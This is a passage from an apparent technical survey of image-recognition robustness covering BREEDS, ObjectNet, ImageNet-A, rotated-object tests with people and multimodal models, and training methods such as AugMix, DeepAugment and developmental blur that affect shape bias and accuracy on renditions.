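The general models score well below the encoder, OpenCLIP H, on both renditions and photographs. From photographs to sketches, OpenCLIP H loses about 11 points, GPT-4o about 10, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5 each. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro, which loses about 17, drops clearly more than the encoder. So most of the general models' shortfall on renditions comes from weaker classification overall, or from the way the test measures it; o4-mini, for example, was more accurate when it received fewer images at a time.

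These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks such as outlining objects and marking changes between images. All ten scored 14 to 36 points higher for getting the content roughly right than for placing it exactly. The benchmark doesn't test the naming of objects in renditions, so its results can't update the table, but they suggest that recognition is not the main weakness of current models.

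### Prompts, answer matching and labels

A classifier always picks a label from its list, but a multimodal model can write anything, so its answer has to be converted to a label before scoring. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how much this conversion affects the score on ImageNet photographs. The same difficulties arise with renditions.

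When Kisel and his co-authors put all 1,000 class names in the prompt, models sometimes answered with a name that wasn't on the list. Earlier studies had counted such answers as wrong. Kisel and his co-authors instead used a text encoder to match each one to the listed class with the closest meaning. This raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, from 43.4% to 52.7%. Letting the model answer freely and then matching its answer in the same way gave 62.0%. For GPT-4o, matching raised accuracy only from 75.4% to 76.4%, and free answers lowered it to 70.9%. No single method suits every model, so a ranking can depend on the method chosen.

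Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, overstate how well models recognize images. With four options, a model can often find the right answer by ruling out three implausible ones. When the researchers replaced random wrong options with classes that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 10 to 15%.

On a test set of renditions, a model that answers "embroidery" when shown an embroidered strawberry gets no credit, even though it has described the picture correctly. Whether it answers this way depends on whether it is prompted to identify what the picture is or what it depicts.

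Encoders are also sensitive to wording, since "a photo of a lighthouse" is a poor description of a cartoon. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* uses both neutral words such as "picture" and specific ones such as "painting" in its training captions for DomainNet. For testing, a common remedy is to average the text encoder's output over many phrasings. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* instead uses one phrase per class, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those of papers that average.

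Faulty labels can also make correct answers count as errors. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation photographs of 625 ImageNet classes and rescored the same predictions. GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and PaliGemma 2, the weakest model they tested, from 37.1% to 47.9%. The largest SigLIP 2 gained 3.0 points. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, did not gain, probably because it had also learned the quirks of those labels. But part of the improvement comes from more generous scoring, which accepts any correct label when an image shows several objects and counts every answer as correct for the 4.3% of images that fit no class.

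Label ambiguity should be less of a problem in ImageNet-R than in ImageNet's photographs, because graduate students removed pictures that needed more than one label. ImageNet-Sketch was cleaned only by its makers, who left in the whole "pirate ship" class and at least one glass of red wine that a classifier could reasonably call a goblet.

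## Unseen subtypes, odd poses and hard photographs, from 2019

A classifier can also fail on an ordinary photograph of an object it has learned, because that particular object is unusual or is photographed in an unusual way. BREEDS, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, three test sets from 2019 and 2020, consist of such images, but only some of the photographs show surface variation. These show an unfamiliar version of the object itself, such as a dog of a breed missing from training, a knitted teapot or a blue banana. A chair lying on its back in a bathroom has a normal surface, and only its presentation is unusual, meaning its pose, background or size in the picture.

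The distinction matters for the texture hypothesis because a network that relied purely on texture should find an overturned chair, which keeps its upholstery, easier to recognize than a knitted teapot.

### BREEDS: different subtypes for training and testing

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests subtype variation with photographs from ImageNet. Like the Icons-50 subtype test, it trains a network on some subtypes of each broad class and tests it on others. The broad classes come from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that includes every ImageNet class.

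WordNet groups words by meaning, so it puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". Its levels are also uneven, with a "dog" branch 25 times as large as the "cat" branch. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by hand to group objects that look alike, and put classes of similar breadth at the same level. The rest of the procedure is automatic.

1. Choose a level of the hierarchy and take the broad classes found there.
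2. Pick the same number of ImageNet classes at random from each broad class. These are its subtypes.
3. Split each broad class's subtypes at random into two halves.
4. Train a network to name the broad class using the first half, then test it on the second.

In the Living-17 task, for example, a network learns "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and is then tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. The number in each task's name is its number of broad classes. These are the results for ResNet-50.

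| Task | Subtypes per class | Familiar subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Unseen, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy falls by 29 to 46 points. The split is random, so the two halves should be about equally hard, and most of the fall must come from unfamiliarity. The earlier test on ImageNet-22K could not rule out that its unseen subtypes were harder.

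For the last column, the researchers kept the network's features fixed and retrained only its final layer, using training photographs of the unseen subtypes. This recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy. The features evidently captured a good deal about the unseen subtypes, but the original final layer combined those features in a way that suited only the subtypes it was trained on. The new layer learned from hundreds of photographs of each subtype in the test, so the recovery doesn't show that the network could have classified them accurately without retraining. Networks trained from the start on those subtypes did better still, so the features also lacked some useful information.

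To check that the tasks were fair, Santurkar and colleagues showed online workers photographs from two unnamed broad classes and asked them to sort new photographs into the two groups. The workers were only slightly less accurate on unseen subtypes than on familiar ones, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within sampling error. On the same two-way choice, the best network was more accurate than the workers on familiar subtypes but less accurate on unseen ones.

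Some of the broad classes are still very loose. In Entity-13, the training half of the "instrument" class includes padlocks, syringes and parking meters, and the test half includes accordions and screwdrivers. These objects share no visible feature. But Living-17 has no such classes and its drop is 34 points, so loose grouping can't be the main cause.

Training on stylized images, which raises shape bias, made the results worse. On Living-17 it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.0% to 79.2% on familiar subtypes and from 58.2% to 44.0% on unseen ones. The network trained on stylized images kept about 55% of its familiar-subtype accuracy on unseen subtypes, compared with 63% for the ordinary one. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important cue in these tasks. This is plausible for animals, since a papillon and a bloodhound both have fur but differ in outline. A preference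 for shape may therefore reduce accuracy on new breeds even if it helps with embroideries.

### ObjectNet: household objects in random positions

People tend to photograph objects in their usual places and the right way up, so a network trained on shared photographs can learn to associate frying pans with stoves. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided this pattern in *ObjectNet* by paying 5,982 online workers to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app gave the worker the name of an object, without a picture of it, and then specified one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera viewpoints. A box with labelled faces, drawn over the camera view, showed the rotation.

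Workers sent in 95,824 photographs for ObjectNet, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. Many of the rejected photographs were pictures of screens, taken by workers who didn't have the object. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images.

ImageNet includes 113 of the classes, so classifiers trained on it can be tested on those without retraining. Barbu and colleagues tried six networks, from AlexNet to the best of 2018. All six scored 40 to 45 points lower on the test than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and the gap hardly changed as networks improved. When seven people were asked which objects were present in a scene, they were right about 95% of the time.

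To find out what caused the drop, the researchers compared the best and worst setting of each control for each class. The gap was about 15 points for rooms and for viewpoints, and 20 for rotations. They concluded that the controls explain much of the drop. These gaps are probably inflated, because the researchers ranked the rooms for each class by the accuracy they observed in them. Each class has only about 40 photographs per room, so a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would put the best room some ten points ahead of the worst.

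Computer-generated images provide better evidence because an experimenter can change one thing at a time. For *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered about 7 million images of 3D models from 54 classes. They retrained eleven pretrained networks on objects in a standard presentation and tested them on new objects. Average accuracy was 82.7% in the standard presentation, and changing a single factor lowered it by the following amounts.

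| Factor changed | Average drop in points |
|---|---|
| Pose | 50.0 |
| Background | 22.1 |
| Size | 20.2 |
| Position in the image | 6.4 |
| Colour of the lighting | 3.2 |

Changes in pose hurt the networks' performance by far the most, and changes in the colour of the lighting hurt it the least. Lighting colour was the only factor here that directly alters how a surface looks, but coloured light is a mild change compared with a new material. Training the networks on some classes in varied poses helped with very similar classes but much less with others, so they hadn't learned a general rule for how objects look when they turn.

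Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that part of the accuracy drop on ObjectNet came from the test procedure. Most ImageNet photographs show one object close up, while ObjectNet scenes often contain several, and a network gets no credit for correctly naming an object other than the target. He drew a box around the target object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes.

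Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original study, and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own runs on whole images, which scored lower than the original ones. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Even under his most generous assumption, accuracy was still at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. He also found wrong labels, and objects that people can identify only after careful study.

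Cropping corrects a scoring fault, but it also enlarges the object and removes the unusual room. The rendered images show that size and background each matter a good deal, so some of the accuracy Borji recovered had been lost to real weaknesses in handling presentation. When Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet photographs to the largest object, accuracy fell. Surroundings seem to help a network on ImageNet and hinder it on ObjectNet, as one would expect if it had learned where objects usually are.

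Retraining the last layer also helped less on ObjectNet than on BREEDS, though the comparison is loose because retraining on BREEDS used far more images. With eight ObjectNet photographs per class, a ResNet-152's accuracy on shared classes rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. Eight images per class had typically added about 37 points on eleven other datasets.

ObjectNet doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from surface variation. The workers used objects they owned, some of which must have had odd colours or materials, but the annotations record only the room, rotation and viewpoint.

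### ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because a network failed

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) selected hard photographs more directly, by keeping only those that existing networks misclassified.

1. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted it if either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. This left 8,925.
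3. They limited how often any one mistake could appear, which left 1,452.
4. They picked 80 clear photographs by hand.

The researchers did this for 200 classes, also drawing on Flickr and a search engine, and collected 7,500 images. They estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of the images correctly.

The failures on ImageNet-A have several causes, which a single score can't separate. Some involve surface appearance. The researchers think networks rely too much on colour and texture in certain dragonfly photographs, and one image that a network confidently labelled a banana got the right label after they changed its colours. Other failures involve surroundings, such as snow that leads a network to predict a shovel, or a feeder that leads it to predict a hummingbird. Frames of a swimming alligator were labelled "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

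The selection also makes the score hard to compare across models. For a network f, it estimates

P(f is right | both ResNet-50s are wrong)

This depends on both how many mistakes f makes and how closely they match ResNet-50's. Suppose ResNet-50 and two other networks each get 10 out of 100 photographs wrong. The first network gets nine of ResNet-50's ten wrong, so it scores 10% on the filtered set. The second gets only five of them wrong, so it scores 50%, though the two networks are equally accurate on the full hundred.

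A newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.2% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. The gap is largely due to the filter. ResNet-152 scores 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained on the same ImageNet photographs, scores 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that better designs are a promising way to improve robustness. DeiT's lead may partly reflect mistakes that differ from those of the network used as the filter, so it doesn't cleanly measure effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. But DeiT-base still gets nearly three-quarters of the photographs wrong, so very different designs must share many of ResNet-50's weaknesses.

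Training with style transfer added only 0.13 points to ResNet-50's score. Pretraining on roughly ten times as many labelled images raised it to 11.4%. If texture were the main reason for these failures, style transfer should have helped more, although improvement is hard to detect when scores are so close to zero.

### People and networks on rotated objects

Pose is the easiest of these changes to isolate. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested both people and networks on it in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects with no background, each upright and in 180 random rotations. They chose the test images using EfficientNet, a network known to handle rotation relatively well. For each object, they took one rotation that EfficientNet labelled correctly and, where they could find one, another that it got wrong.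 The final set had 51 upright and 96 rotated images.

Each question offered two labels, so guessing scores 50%. The wrong label was usually EfficientNet's incorrect answer or its second choice. Twenty-four people took the test. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the rest for 150, followed by flickering coloured noise. They all then repeated the test with no time limit. The researchers gave the same questions to five vision networks, not including EfficientNet, and to six multimodal models.

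| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
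| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People with enough time had no trouble with rotation, while the vision networks lost more than 30 points. Only the two Gemini models matched people. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a multimodal model may be able to use the two labels to reinterpret the picture, or that Gemini's training data may have included more rotated objects. Neither explanation can be tested without knowing more about how Google trained Gemini. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, which is possible partly because an answer outside the two options counted as wrong.

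The choice of images creates the same problem here as in ImageNet-A. The five networks averaged 80.0% on rotations that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54.2% on those it had got wrong, so their overall average of 67.1% depends on the proportion of each. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Even on the easier group, the networks scored well below people with unlimited time.

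When people saw the images for 40 milliseconds, they were about as inaccurate as the networks but made different mistakes. All five networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", presumably because of its thin legs, while people got it right. People, but not the networks, confused a jellyfish with a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues take this to mean that people rely on overall structure even at a glance, while networks rely on details. The stretcher's legs are a local shape rather than a texture, so this example is better evidence that networks neglect global shape than that they depend on texture.

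*AdaLoop* (2026) reports October 2026 results for newer multimodal models on 24 visual tasks, including jigsaws, folding and three-dimensional views. GPT-6 Astra answered 92.6% of the standard questions correctly, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3%. On questions that differed systematically from the standard ones, the scores fell to 80.6%, 73.0% and 48.7%. The results suggest that models still vary widely in how well they handle spatial changes, though the tasks don't measure whether models can name rotated objects.

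### Scores of recent encoders

Encoders trained on web images and captions have greatly raised scores on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. These scores are zero-shot accuracies from the 2025 comparison by Bolya and colleagues.

| Encoder | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, base size | 55.0% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Perception Encoder, base size | 62.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
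| SigLIP 2, large | 84.3% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 89.0% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 90.5% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 92.6% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The largest Perception Encoder scores slightly above the 90% estimated for graduate students on ImageNet-A. On ObjectNet's shared classes, it scores three times ResNet-152's 29% without cropping. Using all 313 classes lowers its score by nine points because there are more labels to confuse.

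Encoders rank differently on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. At base size, Perception Encoder leads SigLIP 2 by 7.4 points on ImageNet-A but trails it by 1.7 on ObjectNet, and it also trails on renditions. An encoder can therefore do relatively well on photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified but relatively poorly on unfamiliar styles or positions.

Changes in training also affect scores on these sets more than scores on ordinary photographs. Bolya and colleagues added heavy random cropping, mirrored copies and changes of brightness and colour strength during training, which raised the ObjectNet score of an earlier version of their encoder by 2.4 points. Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised the largest encoder's score by 1.1 points on ObjectNet and 1.4 on ImageNet-A, but only 0.2 on ImageNet. The videos may have helped because videos often show an object from several angles, but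 the captions were also new, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

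## Training networks to rely less on texture, from 2019

Geirhos and colleagues had raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on Stylized-ImageNet. Their result did not explain why ordinary training leads networks to rely more on texture than on shape, or show whether reducing that reliance would help them recognise more renditions. Researchers later looked for the cause in the standard training procedure, tried simpler ways of altering the training images, and tested the resulting networks on drawings, toys and sculptures.

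### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues first checked whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. In the fairest of these tests, each image showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so the "shape" and the "texture" differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data to do it. The preference for texture therefore seems to come from training on ImageNet rather than from the design of the networks.

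Networks rely on texture partly because of a routine training step called random cropping. The software cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and resizes it to the standard 224 pixels. A small crop of a cat may show fur but no outline, yet it is still labeled "cat". When Hermann and colleagues used a central crop instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. The other three networks they tested gained between 5 and 9 points. All four still relied more on texture than on shape, and their accuracy on ImageNet fell by 3 to 9 points.

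Changing the appearance of the training photographs had a larger effect. Colour distortion raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and random noise to 30.7% when each was applied separately to half the images. Rotating images by quarter turns made no difference. The effects added up when the researchers combined the changes, as this table shows. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

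| Change to training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random crops only) | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes applied to more images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

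The last two networks chose shape more often than texture without training on stylized images. But accuracy on sketches did not rise in step with shape bias. Colour distortion accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, probably because sketches lack colour and the network had learned not to depend on it. After that, shape bias more than doubled, while accuracy on sketches rose by only 2.4 points. The last two changes raised shape bias by 13.5 points but did not improve accuracy on sketches.

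These changes to the images affected shape bias more than the training objective did. SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same photograph, gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But training with labels on images altered in the same way gave 40.4%. That network was as accurate on photographs as the ordinary one, so a higher shape bias doesn't always reduce accuracy.

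Another objective, predicting how far an image has been rotated, raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 32.3%, but mostly because the network became worse at naming textures. The share of texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, while the share of shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

Changing the architecture made a modest difference. Among 16 accurate ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Replacing convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 changed its shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%.

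Hermann and colleagues also found that networks retain much more information about shape than their answers reflect. They trained a linear classifier on the internal features of an ordinary AlexNet to identify the shape in cue-conflict images. It was right 77.9% of the time, and a similar classifier for texture was right 65.6% of the time. In ResNet-50 the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Random guessing would score 6.25%. Information about shape declined in the last layers, where the network combines its features into an answer.

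Mummadi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by retraining very little of a network. They took a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of 20 ImageNet classes, kept every filter fixed, and used stylized images to adjust only the numbers that scale and shift its feature maps. The network then classified 130 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, up from 63. The original filters evidently detected shape already, but the later layers gave their responses too little weight.

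### AugMix and DeepAugment

Data augmentation means altering training images while keeping their labels. Two augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, produce a wide range of altered images without specifically targeting texture.

*AugMix* (2019) combines simple operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colour levels.

1. It applies several randomly chosen chains of operations to the same photograph.
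2. It averages the results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to one.
3. It trains the network to give similar outputs for different altered versions of the photograph, as well as the correct label.

The method averages several short chains of operations because a single long chain adds variety but soon makes an image unrecognisable. The blend can be just as varied and still show the object. Step 3 compares the network's outputs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far several sets of probabilities lie from their average. It is zero when the network gives exactly the same probabilities for every version of the image.

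DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with ImageNet-R, distorts photographs by interfering with another neural network.

1. It passes a photograph through a network whose output is also an image. The researchers used one network that compresses and reconstructs images, and another that increases their resolution.
2. As the photograph passes through, it randomly alters the network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign.
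3. It saves the distorted output with the original label.
4. The classifier then trains on the original photographs and the distorted copies together.

The distortions depend on the content of the photograph and are far more varied than rotations or colour changes, but the object is usually still recognisable. The method also works when the image-producing network has random weights, so it doesn't rely on anything that network has learned.

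Hendrycks and colleagues compared these methods with several others on ImageNet-R. The figures are error rates on the renditions and on photographs from the same 200 classes. All the models except the one in the last row are ResNet-50s.

| Method | Renditions | Photographs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 7.9% | 56.0 |
| Pretraining on the full ImageNet | 62.8% | 7.0% | 55.8 |
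| Added attention layers | 63.2% | 7.0% | 56.2 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1% | 8.1% | 54.0 |
| Style transfer | 58.5% | 8.9% | 49.6 |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 7.1% | 51.8 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 7.5% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% | 8.0% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 68.6% | 25.1% | 43.5 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 58.7% | 6.8% | 51.9 |

Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment each reduce the error on renditions by 5 to 6 percentage points. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduce it by 10.7 points, or about 3,200 of the 30,000 images. This is almost the sum of their separate gains, so they seem to correct largely different mistakes. The best network in the table still gets more than half the renditions wrong.

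Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection helped less than adding speckle noise. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on about a billion Instagram images can help, but they don't treat this as a comparable test because Instagram includes renditions, which ImageNet excludes.

A smaller gap in the last column is an improvement only if the error on renditions also falls, as it does with DeepAugment and AugMix. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial images, gives the smallest gap in the table, but only because it raises the error on photographs by 17.2 points and the error on renditions by 4.7. A classifier that guessed at random among the 200 classes would have a gap of zero and an error of 99.5%.

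Hendrycks and colleagues take the gains from augmentation as support for the texture hypothesis. The gains are consistent with it, but DeepAugment alters colours, edges and small contours as well as texture, so the table doesn't show which of these the networks had relied on too much.

### Separating shape bias from stylization

Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on edge maps to separate the effect of a stronger shape bias from that of more varied training images. Edge maps are black-and-white outlines that another network extracts from photographs. They keep contours but remove nearly all texture, so they should encourage a network to use shape without exposing it to new styles.

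The researchers also made stylized edge maps, and equal blends of an ordinary photograph and a stylized edge map. They trained ResNet-18s on the different kinds of image, then further trained all but the photograph-only network on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs of the 20 classes. The next table gives the networks' answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. Shape bias is calculated from the cue-conflict answers with the usual formula.

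| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

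Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The blended images produced a lower shape bias than plain edge maps but the best accuracy on corrupted images. All four networks trained with style transfer scored above 71% on corrupted images, while the two trained without it scored below 65%. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust to corruption, and that the stronger shape bias is a by-product. Transferring styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings.

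One weakness in their argument is that the ranking of the networks depends on the measure. They count shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps (46) ahead of the one trained on stylized photographs (34). The usual formula reverses this order because the stylized network gave only two texture answers. A separate test supports their ranking, since cutting photographs into 16 squares and shuffling them hurt the edge-map network more. The comparison between edge maps and ordinary photographs doesn't depend on the choice of measure. The researchers found the same overall pattern with larger networks and with 200 classes.

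These results concern noise, blur and similar corruptions. They don't show that shape bias is irrelevant to renditions, where the texture itself has changed.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, provide better evidence on renditions. They used style transfer to combine pairs of ImageNet photographs, giving a chimpanzee, for instance, the surface of a lemon. They then trained ResNet-50s on ordinary photographs together with these mixed images, and varied only the labels of the mixed images. If yₛ is the label of the photograph that supplies the shape and yₜ the label of the one that supplies the texture, the training label is

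y = γyₛ + (1 − γ)yₜ

With γ = 1, the correct answer is "chimpanzee", and with γ = 0 it is "lemon". The researchers preferred γ = 0.8, which trains the network to give 80% of its probability to "chimpanzee" and 20% to "lemon".

An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of ImageNet-R correctly. Training with shape labels raised accuracy to 40.6%, and training with both shape and texture labels raised it to 40.8%, but texture labels alone raised it only to 36.7%. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-Sketch, where accuracy was 23.8% with ordinary training, 27.9% with shape labels, 28.4% with both and 24.3% with texture labels alone.

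The mixed images were made the same way in every case, so greater variety alone can't explain the gain. The network improved on renditions only when it was trained to name an object despite a misleading surface. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that learning to ignore texture helps with renditions, although the 4.4-point gain is a small part of the shortfall.

Adding the texture label brought little further gain on renditions, but it improved accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.2% to 76.9%. Networks need texture to recognise some classes. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues found that a network trained to use shape recognised obelisks well but fur coats poorly. A network trained to use texture did well on brain coral but badly on trolleybuses, whose surface varies with the advertisements on their sides.

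### Comparing shape bias with accuracy on renditions

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested whether shape bias predicts performance across many training methods. They collected 48 ResNet-50s with identical architectures, none trained on images from outside ImageNet, and ran every test with the same software and image preparation. Earlier comparisons had often mixed architectures or copied scores from papers that prepared the images differently.

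Their results allow a direct comparison between the shape-bias score and accuracy on real renditions. This selection shows how loosely the two are related.

| Training method | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Improved standard recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| NoisyMix (blended and noisy images) | 32% | 77.1% | 45.8% | 31.2% |
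| Noisy images | 51% | 67.2% | 36.6% | 20.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial training, small changes | 45% | 72.0% | 41.0% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial training, larger changes | 72% | 54.5% | 34.8% | 18.6% |
| Stylized images only | 81% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% |

The network trained on noisy images and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix have almost the same shape bias, but the second is 10 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. Noise training more than doubled the shape-bias score, but it barely changed accuracy on renditions and reduced accuracy on sketches. Adversarial training with larger changes raised the score further and reduced accuracy on both renditions and sketches.

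The improved standard training recipe from the software library TorchVision lowered shape bias slightly but added 5.4 points on ImageNet-R, more than training on stylized images did. Its higher accuracy on ordinary photographs probably carries over to renditions.

Training only on stylized images helps with renditions, but much less than one might expect from the network's shape bias of 81%. The network gained 4 points on ImageNet-R and 6 on ImageNet-Sketch, but lost 16 on ordinary photographs. NoisyMix gained more on both sets with a shape bias of 32%. The networks of Li and colleagues also gained more than 4 points on ImageNet-R, though Gavrikov and Keuper measured their shape bias at only 28% when trained with shape labels and 26% when trained with both shape and texture labels.

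Among networks trained without adversarial changes, Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation between shape bias and average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. Including Stylized-ImageNet may inflate the correlation, since style transfer also produced the cue-conflict images. For adversarially trained networks, accuracy on these sets was highest at a shape bias of about 50% and was lower above and below that.

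They also found that a higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, the opposite of the trend Hermann and colleagues had seen across 16 architectures. The two findings are compatible because a better architecture can extract more of every cue, whereas changing how a fixed architecture is trained often strengthens one cue at the expense of another.

The same study helps clarify what the shape-bias score measures. Gavrikov and Keuper removed fine detail from photographs, leaving broad outlines. The network trained only on stylized images kept 56% of its usual accuracy on average, while the ordinary network kept 63%. If the stylized network relied mainly on global shape, it should have kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary one. This result, like the stylized network's weakness on blurred photographs, suggests that it depends partly on sharp local contours.

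### The developmental visual diet

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues changed the quality of the images during training. Newborn babies see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision improves over years. Networks normally train on sharp images from the start. The researchers suspected that poor early vision helps because it forces a learner to use large-scale structure before fine detail becomes available. They cite evidence that children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising configurations even after surgery.

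They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to set three properties of the training images.

1. Sharpness. They blur each image to match the visual acuity typical of the simulated age. For a 224-pixel image, an acuity of 20/600 means a blur with a standard deviation of about nine pixels.
2. Contrast. They use the Fourier transform to split the image into waves and delete those whose power is below a threshold. The threshold starts at a small fraction of the strongest wave's power and falls as contrast sensitivity improves.
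3. Colour. They mix the image with a grey copy of itself. If S is the colour sensitivity at a given age, from 0 to 1, the result is (1 − S) × grey image + S × colour image.

The schedule can run at different speeds. The slow version advances by one month with each pass through the training images, so the 25 years take all 300 passes. The medium version advances by two months and the fast one by four, so both leave more passes for training on normal images. The versions also differ somewhat in their contrast settings.

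A ResNet-50 trained conventionally on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 34%. The fast schedule raised it to 70%, the medium one to 83% and the slow one to 90%. Human adults score about 96%. The fast schedule also increased accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 63.0% to 65.0%, but the medium one reduced it by 4.3 points. Eight other architectures, including vision transformers, also gained shape bias on the medium schedule. The shape bias scores are medians over the 16 categories, so they are not exactly comparable with scores that pool all the answers.

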